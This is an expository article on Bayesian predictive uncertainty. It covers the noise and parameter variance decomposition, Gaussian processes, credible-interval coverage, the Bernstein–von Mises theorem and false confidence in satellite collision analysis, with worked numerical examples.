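# Bayesian predictive uncertainty and when it can be trusted

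## How a Bayesian model produces a predictive variance

Bayesian predictive uncertainty is the spread that a Bayesian model attaches to its predictions. To predict rainfall or the price of a flat, a Bayesian modeller starts with a family of models, indexed by parameters. The modeller states how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data, revises those plausibilities using the data, and then averages the models' predictions, weighted by the revised plausibilities. The result is a probability distribution for the new outcome, and its variance is the predictive variance.

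People act on a prediction when its predictive variance is small. When the variance is large, they call in a human, gather more data or decline to predict. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains the usual motive. People may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, but they have a chance to step in if it reports high uncertainty. Whether the variance is reliable enough for this use depends on what goes into it.

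### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write $w$ for the parameters and $D$ for the data. The prior $p(w)$ is a probability distribution over parameter values before the data come in. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability the model gives to the data if $w$ is the true value. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data. The denominator does not depend on $w$ and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

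Suppose a coin is either fair or bent so that it lands heads 80% of the time, and each possibility has a prior probability of 0.5. Three tosses all come up heads. The probability of this is 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.512 for the bent one, so the posterior probability that the coin is bent is 0.512/(0.125 + 0.512), or about 0.80, and the probability that it is fair is about 0.20.

### Predicting by averaging

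To predict the next outcome $y$ at an input $x$, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. For the coin, the probability of another head is 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5, or about 0.74. Rasmussen and Williams, in the chapter *Regression* of their 2006 textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, contrast this averaging with non-Bayesian schemes, which typically choose a single parameter value by some criterion and use only that value to predict. Statisticians call this the plug-in approach. In this example, it would use only the bent coin and give a probability of 0.8.

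A plug-in prediction uses the parameter estimate as if it were the true value. The true value may be higher or lower, and a different value would shift the prediction. The plug-in leaves out this uncertainty, so its intervals are too narrow and it gives too little probability to extreme outcomes.

Plugging in even the best possible estimate can give a different prediction from averaging over the posterior. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) works through a sequence of zeros and ones in which, after five observations, the posterior mean probability of a zero is about 0.583. Plugging in that mean gives the same answer as averaging for the next outcome, but not for the next two. The plug-in probability of two zeros is 0.583 squared, or 0.340, while the posterior predictive probability is 0.375. The difference of 0.035 is exactly the posterior variance of the unknown probability.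 It arises because a first zero would be evidence that zeros are common, which makes a second more likely, and the plug-in calculation ignores that evidence by keeping the probability fixed.

### Noise variance and parameter variance

How much wider should the prediction be? Call $m(w)$ the mean outcome at $x$ if the parameters are $w$, and $s^2(w)$ the variance of the outcome around that mean. For a given $w$, the average of $y^2$ is $s^2(w) + m(w)^2$. Averaging over the posterior and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the law of total variance:

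$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[s^2(w)\big]}_{\text{noise variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(m(w)\big)}_{\text{parameter variance}}$$

The noise variance is what would remain if the true parameters were known. The parameter variance comes from not knowing them, and it measures how much the mean prediction varies across plausible parameters. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues make the same split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), calling the noise part aleatoric and the parameter part epistemic, as most of the machine-learning literature does.

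Modellers often can't do the integrals, so they draw a handful of parameter values from the posterior (or train a handful of networks) and compute both terms from the resulting models. The noise variance is the average of the sampled models' variances, and the parameter variance is the variance of their means. If two models predict means of 2 and 4, each with noise variance 1, the average variance is 1, the variance of the means is 1, and the predictive variance is their sum, 2.

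The split between parameter variance and noise variance depends on the model as well as on the world. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the inputs. For example, if a model predicts the prices of flats without any information on location, price differences between neighbourhoods are part of its noise, and more sales data will not remove them. If the postcode is added as an input, parameters describe those differences and can be learned from the data. Researchers usually distinguish the two terms by saying that more data can shrink the parameter variance but not the noise variance, although they dispute whether "epistemic" should simply mean "reducible".

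### A regression worked by hand

The simple regression model $y = wx + \varepsilon$ illustrates the whole calculation. The noise $\varepsilon$ and the prior for the slope $w$ are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The data are ten pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ whose squared inputs add up to 9.

The prior contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ to the logarithm of the posterior, and each observation contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}(y_i - wx_i)^2$. The terms in $w^2$ add up to $-\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \sum x_i^2)w^2$, which is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10\,w^2$ because $\sum x_i^2 = 9$. In the logarithm of a Gaussian density with variance $v$, the coefficient of $w^2$ is $-1/(2v)$, so the posterior for $w$ is Gaussian with variance 1/10. Its precision, the inverse of variance, is 10, of which 9 comes from the data and 1 from the prior. The posterior mean is $\sum x_i y_i / 10$. If $\sum x_i y_i = 18$, the posterior mean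 is 1.8, pulled slightly towards zero from the least-squares estimate of 2.

At a new input $x$ the mean prediction is $wx$, and its variance over the posterior is $0.1x^2$. Adding the noise variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = 1 + 0.1x^2$$

which is 1.1 at $x = 1$ and 11 at $x = 10$. The second input lies far outside the data: since the squares of all ten training inputs add up to 9, none of them can exceed 3 in size. Uncertainty about the slope hardly matters close to the origin, but at $x = 10$ it accounts for ten elevenths of the variance.

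| | $x = 1$ | $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 1.8 | 18 |
| Noise variance | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter variance | 0.1 | 10 |
| Predictive variance | 1.1 | 11 |
| 95% interval, posterior predictive | ± 2.06 | ± 6.50 |
| 95% interval, plug-in | ± 1.96 | ± 1.96 |

The intervals in the fifth row are credible intervals, which contain a stated share of the posterior or posterior predictive probability. The plug-in interval contains about 94% of the posterior predictive probability at $x = 1$, close to the stated share, but about 45% at $x = 10$. Both methods give intervals with the same centre. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), a study that compares language models' predictions with Bayesian and plug-in references, makes the same point about regression in general, that when the point estimate equals the posterior mean, the plug-in method falls short only because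 it omits the parameter-variance term.

The outcomes $y_i$ do not appear in this calculation and affect only the posterior mean. If the ten outcomes had lain along a line or a parabola, or had jumped about by hundreds of units, the posterior variance of the slope would still be 0.1 and the predictive variance at $x = 1$ would still be 1.1. Rasmussen and Williams note in *Regression* that this is a property of the Gaussian distribution, and it holds whenever the modeller fixes the noise variance in advance. If the modeller estimates the noise variance from the data, the outcomes do affect the predictive variance, since large residuals raise the estimate. With the noise variance fixed, the predictive variance depends only on the model and the inputs. It therefore doesn't measure how well the model fits, which matters to anyone who uses it to judge how far to trust a prediction.

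### The entropy version for classification

Variance suits numerical outcomes. For class labels such as "benign" and "malignant", researchers usually measure spread by entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The decomposition has the same shape as before:

$$\underbrace{H\big(y \mid x, D\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

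Expected entropy corresponds to the noise variance. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) argues that fixing one hypothesis removes the uncertainty about hypotheses, so any remaining entropy must come from the outcome itself. Since the right hypothesis is unknown, this entropy is averaged over the posterior. The rest of the predictive entropy is the mutual information, which *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) defines as the reduction in predictive entropy that would come from knowing the parameters. It also equals the expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior over the parameters from observing a label at $x$, so it can guide the choice of which example to label next.

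The following cases each have two equally plausible parameter values and two classes, with entropy in bits.

| Probability of class A under each parameter value | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

All three predictions are an even split, so they have the same total entropy. In the first row, every parameter value gives even odds. In the second, the parameter values give strongly conflicting predictions, and learning which is right would remove most of the uncertainty. The third row illustrates a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues, reported by Gillis and Trappenberg, that mutual information stays low when the members of an ensemble make vague but different predictions. The low value is correct by the definition of mutual information, because one more label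 would provide little evidence about whether 0.6 or 0.4 is right, but it is a poor measure of disagreement itself.

Entropy also applies to numerical outcomes, where it can detect differences that variance misses. Suppose one parameter value implies that $y$ is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and another implies a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The two means are equal, so the parameter variance is zero even though the two distributions are very different. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends mutual information for this kind of disagreement. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), mutual information and parameter variance roughly track each other when each parameter value gives a near-Gaussian prediction with about the same noise variance, but diverge when the predictions have several peaks, heavy tails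 or strongly varying noise. The hand-worked regression is an example of the first case. Its mutual information is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 0.1x^2)$, or 0.05 at $x = 1$ and 1.20 at $x = 10$ in natural units, so it rises and falls with the parameter variance.

Separating parameter uncertainty from noise changes decisions in practice. Depeweg and colleagues trained Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, on three toy problems with complex noise. Over 150 rounds, they used the networks' uncertainty to select points to add to the training set. On a problem whose noise level varied with the input, selecting by mutual information, which measures parameter uncertainty, gave a test log-likelihood of −1.79, against −1.92 for selecting by total entropy (higher is better). On a small simulated control problem, the figures were 1.18 and 0.57. On a third problem,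 with two-peaked noise, they were nearly equal, at −2.04 and −2.06, because total and parameter uncertainty rose together. In the control problem, parameter uncertainty also depended on more than the number of nearby data points. It was highest in a corner where the system's behaviour was hard to learn, while the data were scarcest in a different corner.

### Gaussian processes

A straight line is a strong assumption, and many modellers prefer to assume only that the unknown function is smooth. They can do this with a Gaussian process, which puts the prior on the function itself. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions $f$ such that the values of $f$ at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean function, often set to zero, gives the expected value at each input, and its covariance function, or kernel, $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between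 the values at two inputs. The standard example is the squared exponential kernel, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}|x - x'|^2)$, under which function values are almost equal at nearby inputs and practically independent at distant ones.

*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) describes prediction in two steps, first conditioning the process on the data to get a posterior over functions, then averaging the distribution of the response at the new input over that posterior. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$ the answer has a closed form. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between the training inputs and the new input $x_*$. Then

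$$\mathrm{Var}(f_* \mid D) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

This is the parameter variance, with the function in place of the parameters. The first term is the prior variance at $x_*$, and the second is the reduction due to the data. The reduction cannot be negative, so this variance never exceeds the prior variance, as *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) also states. The outcomes again do not appear in the formula. Adding $\sigma^2$ gives the predictive variance of a new noisy observation.

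The linear regression above is a Gaussian process with kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$. Putting the ten observations into the formula gives $x_*^2 - 0.9x_*^2 = 0.1x_*^2$, as before.

With a squared exponential kernel, by contrast, the variance of the function at a distance $d$ from a single noise-free observation is $1 - \exp(-d^2)$. This is zero at the observation, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost the prior value of 1 at a distance of 3. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* explains that, in general, one measurement multiplies the standard deviation of a function value by $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the measurement and that function value. This factor doesn't depend on the value measured, so a surprising measurement leaves the same uncertainty as an expected one, although it shifts the mean further.

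In the straight-line model the variance grows without limit as $x$ moves away from the origin, but in the squared exponential model it levels off at a maximum that the modeller chose before seeing any data.

### Judging a predictive distribution

A variance is only useful if it is related to the errors that actually occur, which statisticians can check in several ways. Coverage is how often the intervals built by a procedure contain the true value over repeated use. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the probability by construction, but its coverage depends on what actually happens and could be any percentage. Predictions are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since someone who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day can be calibrated without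 showing which days are more likely to be wet.

The log score rewards sharpness as well. It is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the prediction gave to what happened. Many authors flip the sign and report it as a loss, and for a Gaussian prediction with mean $m$ and variance $v$ the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi v) + \frac{(y - m)^2}{2v}$$

The first term grows with the variance, so an unnecessarily wide distribution has a higher loss. The second grows as the outcome gets farther from the mean, relative to the variance. Suppose the outcome at $x = 10$ in the regression misses the mean by 5. The posterior predictive distribution, with variance 11, has a loss of 3.3, and the plug-in, with variance 1, has a loss of 13.4. If the outcome had equaled the mean, the plug-in would have had the lower loss, 0.9 compared with 2.1.

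In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams use the same loss to compare methods for predicting a torque in a seven-jointed robot arm from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. They standardise the loss so that a fixed Gaussian with the mean and variance of the training data scores about zero. Lower scores are better. Linear regression scored −1.29 and an approximate Gaussian process scored −2.25. Two other methods got no score because they produced only point predictions.

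The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected loss in log score from predicting with one distribution when another is true. If the posterior predictive distribution in the regression were the true distribution of the outcome, the plug-in distribution would lose an average of 3.8 in log score at $x = 10$ and 0.002 at $x = 1$.

Aitchison showed in 1975 that plug-in prediction is systematically worse than using the posterior predictive distribution. Until then, plugging in the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the data most probable) was the conventional wisdom, according to *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (2012). *Variational Prediction* (2023) summarises his main result, which is that the posterior predictive distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, averaged over parameters drawn from the prior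 and data drawn from the model.

For Gaussian data with a known variance, he proved the stronger result that the posterior predictive distribution under a flat prior has a lower expected KL divergence than the plug-in for every true mean. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on choosing a prior that happens to suit the true mean. When one measurement with noise variance 1 is used to predict a second from the same source, the plug-in is a Gaussian of variance 1 centred on the measurement, and its expected divergence is 0.5 whatever the true mean. The posterior predictive distribution has the same centre but variance 2, which lowers the expected divergence to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, about 0.35, again for every true mean. However, *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regression* (2023) notes that another prior beats the flat one when there are three or more means to estimate.

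All of these results assume that the data come from some member of the model family. A model is misspecified if no parameter value gives the true distribution of the data. The straight-line model is misspecified if the true relation is curved, or if the noise is larger at some inputs than at others. Bayes' rule still gives a posterior in that case. For ten inputs whose squares add up to 9, the posterior variance of the slope is still 0.1, even if no slope is correct.

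## What is guaranteed when the model is right

Even a correct model can give 95% intervals that miss the truth far more than 5% of the time, depending on what "correct" means. In the strong sense, the true parameter is a random draw from the prior, and the data come from the model with that parameter. The 95% guarantee is then exact at any sample size. In a weaker sense, the data come from the model with some fixed parameter, and the prior is only the modeller's choice. The guarantees are then approximate, apply only to large samples, and have exceptions.

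### Coverage averaged over the prior

On the strong reading, 95% credible intervals contain the true parameter exactly 95% of the time. To prove it, let $C(D)$ be an interval with posterior probability 0.95 given the data $D$. This means that $P(w \in C(D) \mid D) = 0.95$ for every dataset, and averaging over datasets leaves the number unchanged:

$$P\big(w \in C(D)\big) = \int P\big(w \in C(D) \mid D\big)\, p(D)\, dD = 0.95$$

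The same probability can be worked out in the other order, by fixing $w$ and letting the data vary. For a fixed $w$, the chance that the interval contains $w$ is the coverage at $w$, so

$$\int \text{coverage}(w)\; p(w)\, dw = 0.95$$

The argument also works for predictive intervals, with a new outcome in place of $w$. Programmers use the identity to check their software, in a test called simulation-based calibration.

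A credible interval's coverage can be correct on average over the prior but vary widely with the true parameter value. Suppose we make one observation $y = \mu + \varepsilon$ of an unknown mean $\mu$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the prior on $\mu$ is also Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior is Gaussian with mean $y/2$ and variance 1/2, so the 95% credible interval is $y/2 \pm 1.39$. The interval's centre is $|\varepsilon - \mu|/2$ from $\mu$, so the interval contains $\mu$ when $|\varepsilon - \mu| \le 2.77$. For a fixed $\mu$, the coverage is therefore $\Phi(\mu + 2.77) - \Phi(\mu - 2.77)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

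| True mean | Coverage, interval for the mean | Coverage, predictive interval for a second observation | Prior probability of a mean at least this far from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95.1% | 32% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 89.4% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 78.9% | 0.3% |

Means near 0 are common under the prior, and the interval covers them more often than the stated 95%, which offsets its poor coverage of the rare means far from 0. The posterior variance is 0.5 in every row, so the analyst sees an interval of the same width whether its coverage is 99% or 41%. The predictive interval's coverage falls less because two thirds of its variance is noise variance, which the analyst has specified correctly.

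The average coverage depends on the means being drawn from the prior. If they instead come from a Gaussian with variance 9, average coverage of the interval for the mean drops to 62%.

### A forecaster's certainty of being calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved a different kind of result, for forecasters who make a long run of predictions. Each evening a forecaster uses everything observed so far to state the probability of rain the next day. The forecaster is coherent, which here means all the forecasts are conditional probabilities from one joint distribution over sequences of wet and dry days.

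Suppose a rule, such as "every day with a forecast between 65% and 75%", selects days using only information available beforehand. Dawid showed that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast on those days and the proportion that turn out wet goes to zero with probability 1. Each day's error (1 for rain or 0 for none, minus the forecast) has mean zero given the past, so the errors behave like winnings in a fair game and their running average goes to zero.

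The theorem's probability of 1 comes from the forecaster's own distribution, so the theorem describes what a coherent forecaster must believe and assumes nothing about the actual weather. If it rains on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%, the forecasts will be badly wrong forever. But the forecaster gave each day's actual weather a probability of at most one half, so the first 20 days have a probability of no more than one in a million, and the infinite sequence has probability zero. A coherent forecaster therefore remains certain of being calibrated in the end, however bad the record so far. Dawid himself thought the theorem's implications for the theory of coherence were destructive.

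The philosopher Gordon Belot used this kind of certainty as an objection to Bayesianism in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His main target was the related theorem that Bayesians are certain their beliefs will converge to the truth. In a small example of the problem, an observer of coin tosses gives a probability of one half to heads eventually stopping for good. If they do stop, she gives a probability of $2^{-k}$ to the last head being on toss $k$, and treats all the tosses before it as fair. If they never stop, she takes the coin to be fair throughout.

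Suppose the tenth toss is a head and the next 20 are tails. Her probability that heads have stopped is now 0.9995. A head on toss 31 cuts it to about one in a billion, and a further 41 tails bring it back to 0.9995. Some sequences continue like this forever, with longer and longer runs of tails between the heads, so her probability never settles, but she gives all such sequences together a probability of zero.

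Belot argues that these failures are typical in the topological sense. Whatever the first tosses were, one continuation pushes her probability up and another pushes it down. The sequences on which she reaches the truth form a meagre set, which is a countable union of sets full of gaps and counts as negligible in topology. Bayesians must therefore be certain that the typical case won't happen, and Belot thinks rationality should at least permit some doubt.

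Philosophers and statisticians have replied to Belot in several ways. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possibility* (2015), notes that after a large but finite number of observations, a Bayesian can still give positive probability to being far from the truth. Elga, in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), notes that the convergence theorems require countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. A Bayesian who doesn't accept that rule can doubt that their beliefs will converge to the truth. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that Belot's standard is self-defeating. On a topologically typical sequence, the proportion of heads keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so anyone who used topology to judge modesty would have to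 expect this of every coin.

That last reply seems decisive against using topology to measure what to expect, but Dawid's difficulty remains. Coherent forecasters, good or bad, are equally certain of their own calibration, so their certainty gives nobody else a reason to rely on their forecasts.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

On the weaker reading, the main guarantee is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. It concerns one fixed true parameter $w_0$ and doesn't require the prior to describe anything real. Kleijn (2013), in *Semiparametric posterior limits*, gives a standard version with these conditions:

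- The observations are independent draws from the model with parameter $w_0$. The parameter space has finitely many dimensions, $w_0$ is not on its boundary, and different parameter values give different distributions.
- Near $w_0$ the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic. Its expected curvature per observation, the Fisher information $I$, is an invertible matrix.
- The prior density is continuous and positive at $w_0$.
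- For any fixed distance, some statistical test can separate $w_0$ from all parameters farther away than that, with error probabilities that go to zero as data accumulate.

The posterior then approaches a Gaussian centred on an efficient estimate $\hat w$, such as the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance $(nI)^{-1}$ for $n$ observations. This convergence is in total variation, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set goes to zero.

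The prior's influence fades as $n$ grows because the log posterior is the log prior, which stays fixed, plus $n$ log-likelihood terms. Near the peak, these terms sum to roughly $-\tfrac{1}{2}nI(w - \hat w)^2$ for a single parameter, so nearly all the posterior probability lies in a region whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A continuous prior hardly varies over such a small region, so it acts as a constant factor, which cancels when the posterior is normalised. The condition on tests ensures that the posterior probability of distant parameters goes to zero.

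Credible intervals become confidence intervals because the posterior variance matches the sampling variance of $\hat w$. The posterior is a Gaussian around $\hat w$ with variance $1/(nI)$. Over repeated samples, $\hat w$ is Gaussian around $w_0$ with the same variance (Bochkina, 2022, *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*). The interval within 1.96 standard deviations of $\hat w$ therefore holds 95% of the posterior probability and also contains $w_0$ in 95% of samples. The variances match because the expected curvature of the log-likelihood equals the variance of its slope when the model is correct, which is generally not true when the model is wrong.

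In the example with a true mean of 3, coverage rises from 41% with one observation to 86% with 10, 94.1% with 100 and 94.9% with 1,000. Kleijn suggests that in smooth models the approximation becomes good somewhere between several hundred and several thousand observations. For predictions in such models, the parameter variance falls like $1/n$, leaving the noise variance.

Some models violate the conditions without losing coverage. Suppose waiting times follow an exponential distribution with rate 1 that starts at an unknown point $w$. The likelihood drops to zero when $w$ passes the shortest observed time, so it has no smooth peak. Kleijn shows that the posterior approaches a reversed exponential distribution that peaks at that time and whose width shrinks like $1/n$. Its credible intervals still match confidence intervals, although better estimates of $w$ exist. Neural networks are a harder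 case because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same, so different parameter values can give the same distribution.

### Models with infinitely many parameters

The difference between "almost every truth" and "every truth" matters for a Gaussian process prior, which covers functions that no finite list of parameters can describe. Doob proved in 1949 that, for independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the truth except for a set of truths to which the prior gives probability zero. Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, explains that this set is usually small in finite-dimensional problems but can be very large in infinite-dimensional ones. Freedman showed that the pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior concentrates on the truth are meagre, in the same sense as in Belot's argument. Schwartz had already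 proved in 1965 that the posterior concentrates on the truth if suitable tests exist and the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth.

A posterior can converge to the truth and still have very poor coverage. Suppose an analyst describes a function by the coefficients $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of waves of increasing frequency, observes each coefficient with Gaussian noise of variance $1/n$, and gives coefficient $i$ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/i^2$. The posterior variance of coefficient $i$ is then $1/(i^2 + n)$, and these variances add up to about $1.57/\sqrt{n}$.

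Suppose the true function is rougher than typical draws from the prior, with $w_i^2 = i^{-1.5}$. The posterior mean shrinks the high-frequency coefficients too much, and the squared error from this shrinkage is about $1.67/n^{1/4}$.

| $n$ | Total posterior variance | Squared error from shrinkage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.152 | 0.527 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0157 | 0.167 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00157 | 0.0527 | 34 |

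The posterior mean's error goes to zero, but the posterior variance shrinks much faster. A 95% credible ball around the posterior mean therefore has coverage close to zero, and more data make the mismatch worse. This happens even though the noise model is right and the prior puts positive probability on functions arbitrarily close to the true one.

Credible regions can have poor coverage even when the truth is drawn from the prior. Cox studied a smoothness prior on a regression curve in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression* (1993). For almost every curve drawn from that prior, the coverage of many credible regions falls below any positive level at infinitely many sample sizes. Coverage averaged over the prior can still be exact, because only a small share of the curves need have very poor coverage at any one sample size. In *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with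 Infinite-Dimensional Parameters* (1999), Freedman found that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem also fails in about the simplest infinite-dimensional model, an infinite list of Gaussian means.

Later results are more encouraging, though each has a limitation. Kleijn (2017) proves that enlarging credible sets gives them asymptotic coverage under a condition relating the prior to the true distribution. Castillo and Nickl recover a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem by measuring distance between functions with less weight on high frequencies. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, in *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets* (2015), get coverage by excluding true functions whose roughness lies at frequencies not yet detectable from the data.

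Yano and Kato (2018), in *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions*, bound the coverage error at finite sample sizes for regressions whose number of coefficients $p$ grows with the sample size $n$. The bound gets worse as the prior becomes less flat near the truth. When the noise variance is unknown, their proof needs $p^2(\log n)^3/n$ to go to zero, while earlier proofs needed $p^3/n$ to go to zero. For several kinds of curve estimation, the coverage error of their credible sets falls as a power of $n$, while that of classical bands based on extreme-value theory can fall as slowly as $1/\log n$.

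### False confidence

Coverage concerns intervals that change with the data, but an analyst may instead want the posterior probability of one fixed statement, such as "these satellites will miss each other". Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, published in 2019, proved that for any true parameter value there is a false statement to which the posterior gives at least 99% probability in at least 99% of datasets. The theorem also holds for other choices of these two percentages.

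The proof uses a neighbourhood around the true parameter value. If the posterior density is bounded, a small enough neighbourhood has almost no posterior probability, so the false statement that the parameter lies outside it has a probability close to 1. In the hand-worked regression, the posterior variance of the slope was 0.1, so the posterior density never exceeds 1.26. If the true slope is 2, the statement "the slope is more than 0.005 away from 2" is false but has a posterior probability of at least 98.7%, whatever the data.

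That statement would mislead nobody in practice, and critics have objected that the theorem affects only trivial ones. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) accepts that the original theorem proves only that affected statements exist, and partly describes which ones they are. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) responds to the critics with a simulation of 1,000 normal samples of 25 observations each, in which a standard default posterior often gave high probability to a nontrivial false hypothesis.

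*An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (Carmichael and Williams, 2018) found the most extreme cases in nonlinear functions of several parameters. One example is the ratio of two Gaussian means, 0.1 and 0.01, whose true value is 10. With noise variance 1 and 100 observations of each, the posterior probability of the interval from 6 to 14 was at most 5% in over 80% of simulated datasets.

Two satellites collide if their distance at closest approach is less than their combined radius $R$. Tracking data give an estimate of their relative position in a plane, with standard deviation $S$ in each direction. Under a flat prior, the probability of collision is the posterior probability that this position lies within a disc of radius $R$ around zero. Its maximum, reached when the best estimate is a direct hit, is $1 - \exp(-R^2/2S^2)$. When $S$ is ten times $R$, this is 0.5%, so the operator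 always calculates at least a 99.5% probability of safety. Balch and colleagues note that ratios above ten are normal, since tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres and satellites are metres across. Worse data therefore make the satellites look safer, an effect engineers call probability dilution.

Operators compensate by acting on small probabilities. A NASA team treated any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk, and Balch and colleagues calculated how often the probability would exceed this threshold when a head-on collision was coming.

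| $S/R$ | Lowest possible probability of safety | Head-on collisions flagged as high risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 64.8% |
| above 33.74 | above 99.95% | 0% |

For a combined radius of five metres, the threshold cannot detect any collision until the tracking error falls below about 170 metres.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, traced the problem to converting position into distance. Noise tends to push the observed position away from zero. If each coordinate has noise variance $\sigma^2$, this adds $2\sigma^2$ to the average squared distance, and the posterior's spread around the observed position adds another $2\sigma^2$. In their example, the true distance is 1.99, the collision threshold is 2 and $\sigma$ is 2.5. The true squared distance is about 4, but its posterior mean averages 29 over repeated data. For an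 observed distance of 5, the 90% credible interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57, so it excludes a collision.

They propose a confidence distribution instead, which looks like a posterior but is built to have correct coverage, based on how the estimated distance varies over repeated samples. For the same observation, its 90% interval runs from 0 to 8.63. In simulations with the same true distance, at which the satellites only just collide, it gave more than 95% confidence that the satellites were safe in about 5% of datasets.

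In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied that this works only for one-sided statements such as "the distance is less than 2". They set the true distance to 2 and considered the false statement that it is either below 1.5 or above 2.5. The confidence distribution usually gave that statement high confidence. They conceded that one-sided statements are the ones a satellite navigator needs.

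Balch and colleagues propose giving up additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. Both "collision" and "no collision" can then get low support when the data are poor. They would have operators manoeuvre whenever an uncertainty ellipsoid around the estimated separation overlaps the collision region, which caps the rate of missed collisions at a chosen level. The ellipsoids grow with the tracking error, so poor data lead to more manoeuvres.

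A Bayesian can answer that the collision probability is right whenever the prior is right. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) agrees that false confidence disappears if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. Suppose the separations of passing objects really are spread evenly over a region much wider than the tracking error, and $S$ is ten times $R$. Of 1,000 encounters with a best estimate of a direct hit, about five will end in collision, as the calculation predicts. Balch and colleagues focus on those five, in each of which the operator saw a 99.5% probability of safety. The overall collision rate is relevant to weighing the cost of a manoeuvre against the expected damage, while the high probability of safety shown before each collision is relevant to limiting the share of collisions that go undetected.

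In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (2019), Hejduk, Snow and Newman, writing for NASA's collision-risk programme, accept that the collision probability can give a false sense of safety. They still recommend using it in the same way to decide whether to act, even when tracking is poor. But the Bayesian answer requires the calculated probabilities to match real collision rates. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the sum of these probabilities may not give the long-run frequency of collisions, because the calculation rests on a questionable hidden assumption.

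## How the prior sets the variance where the data say little

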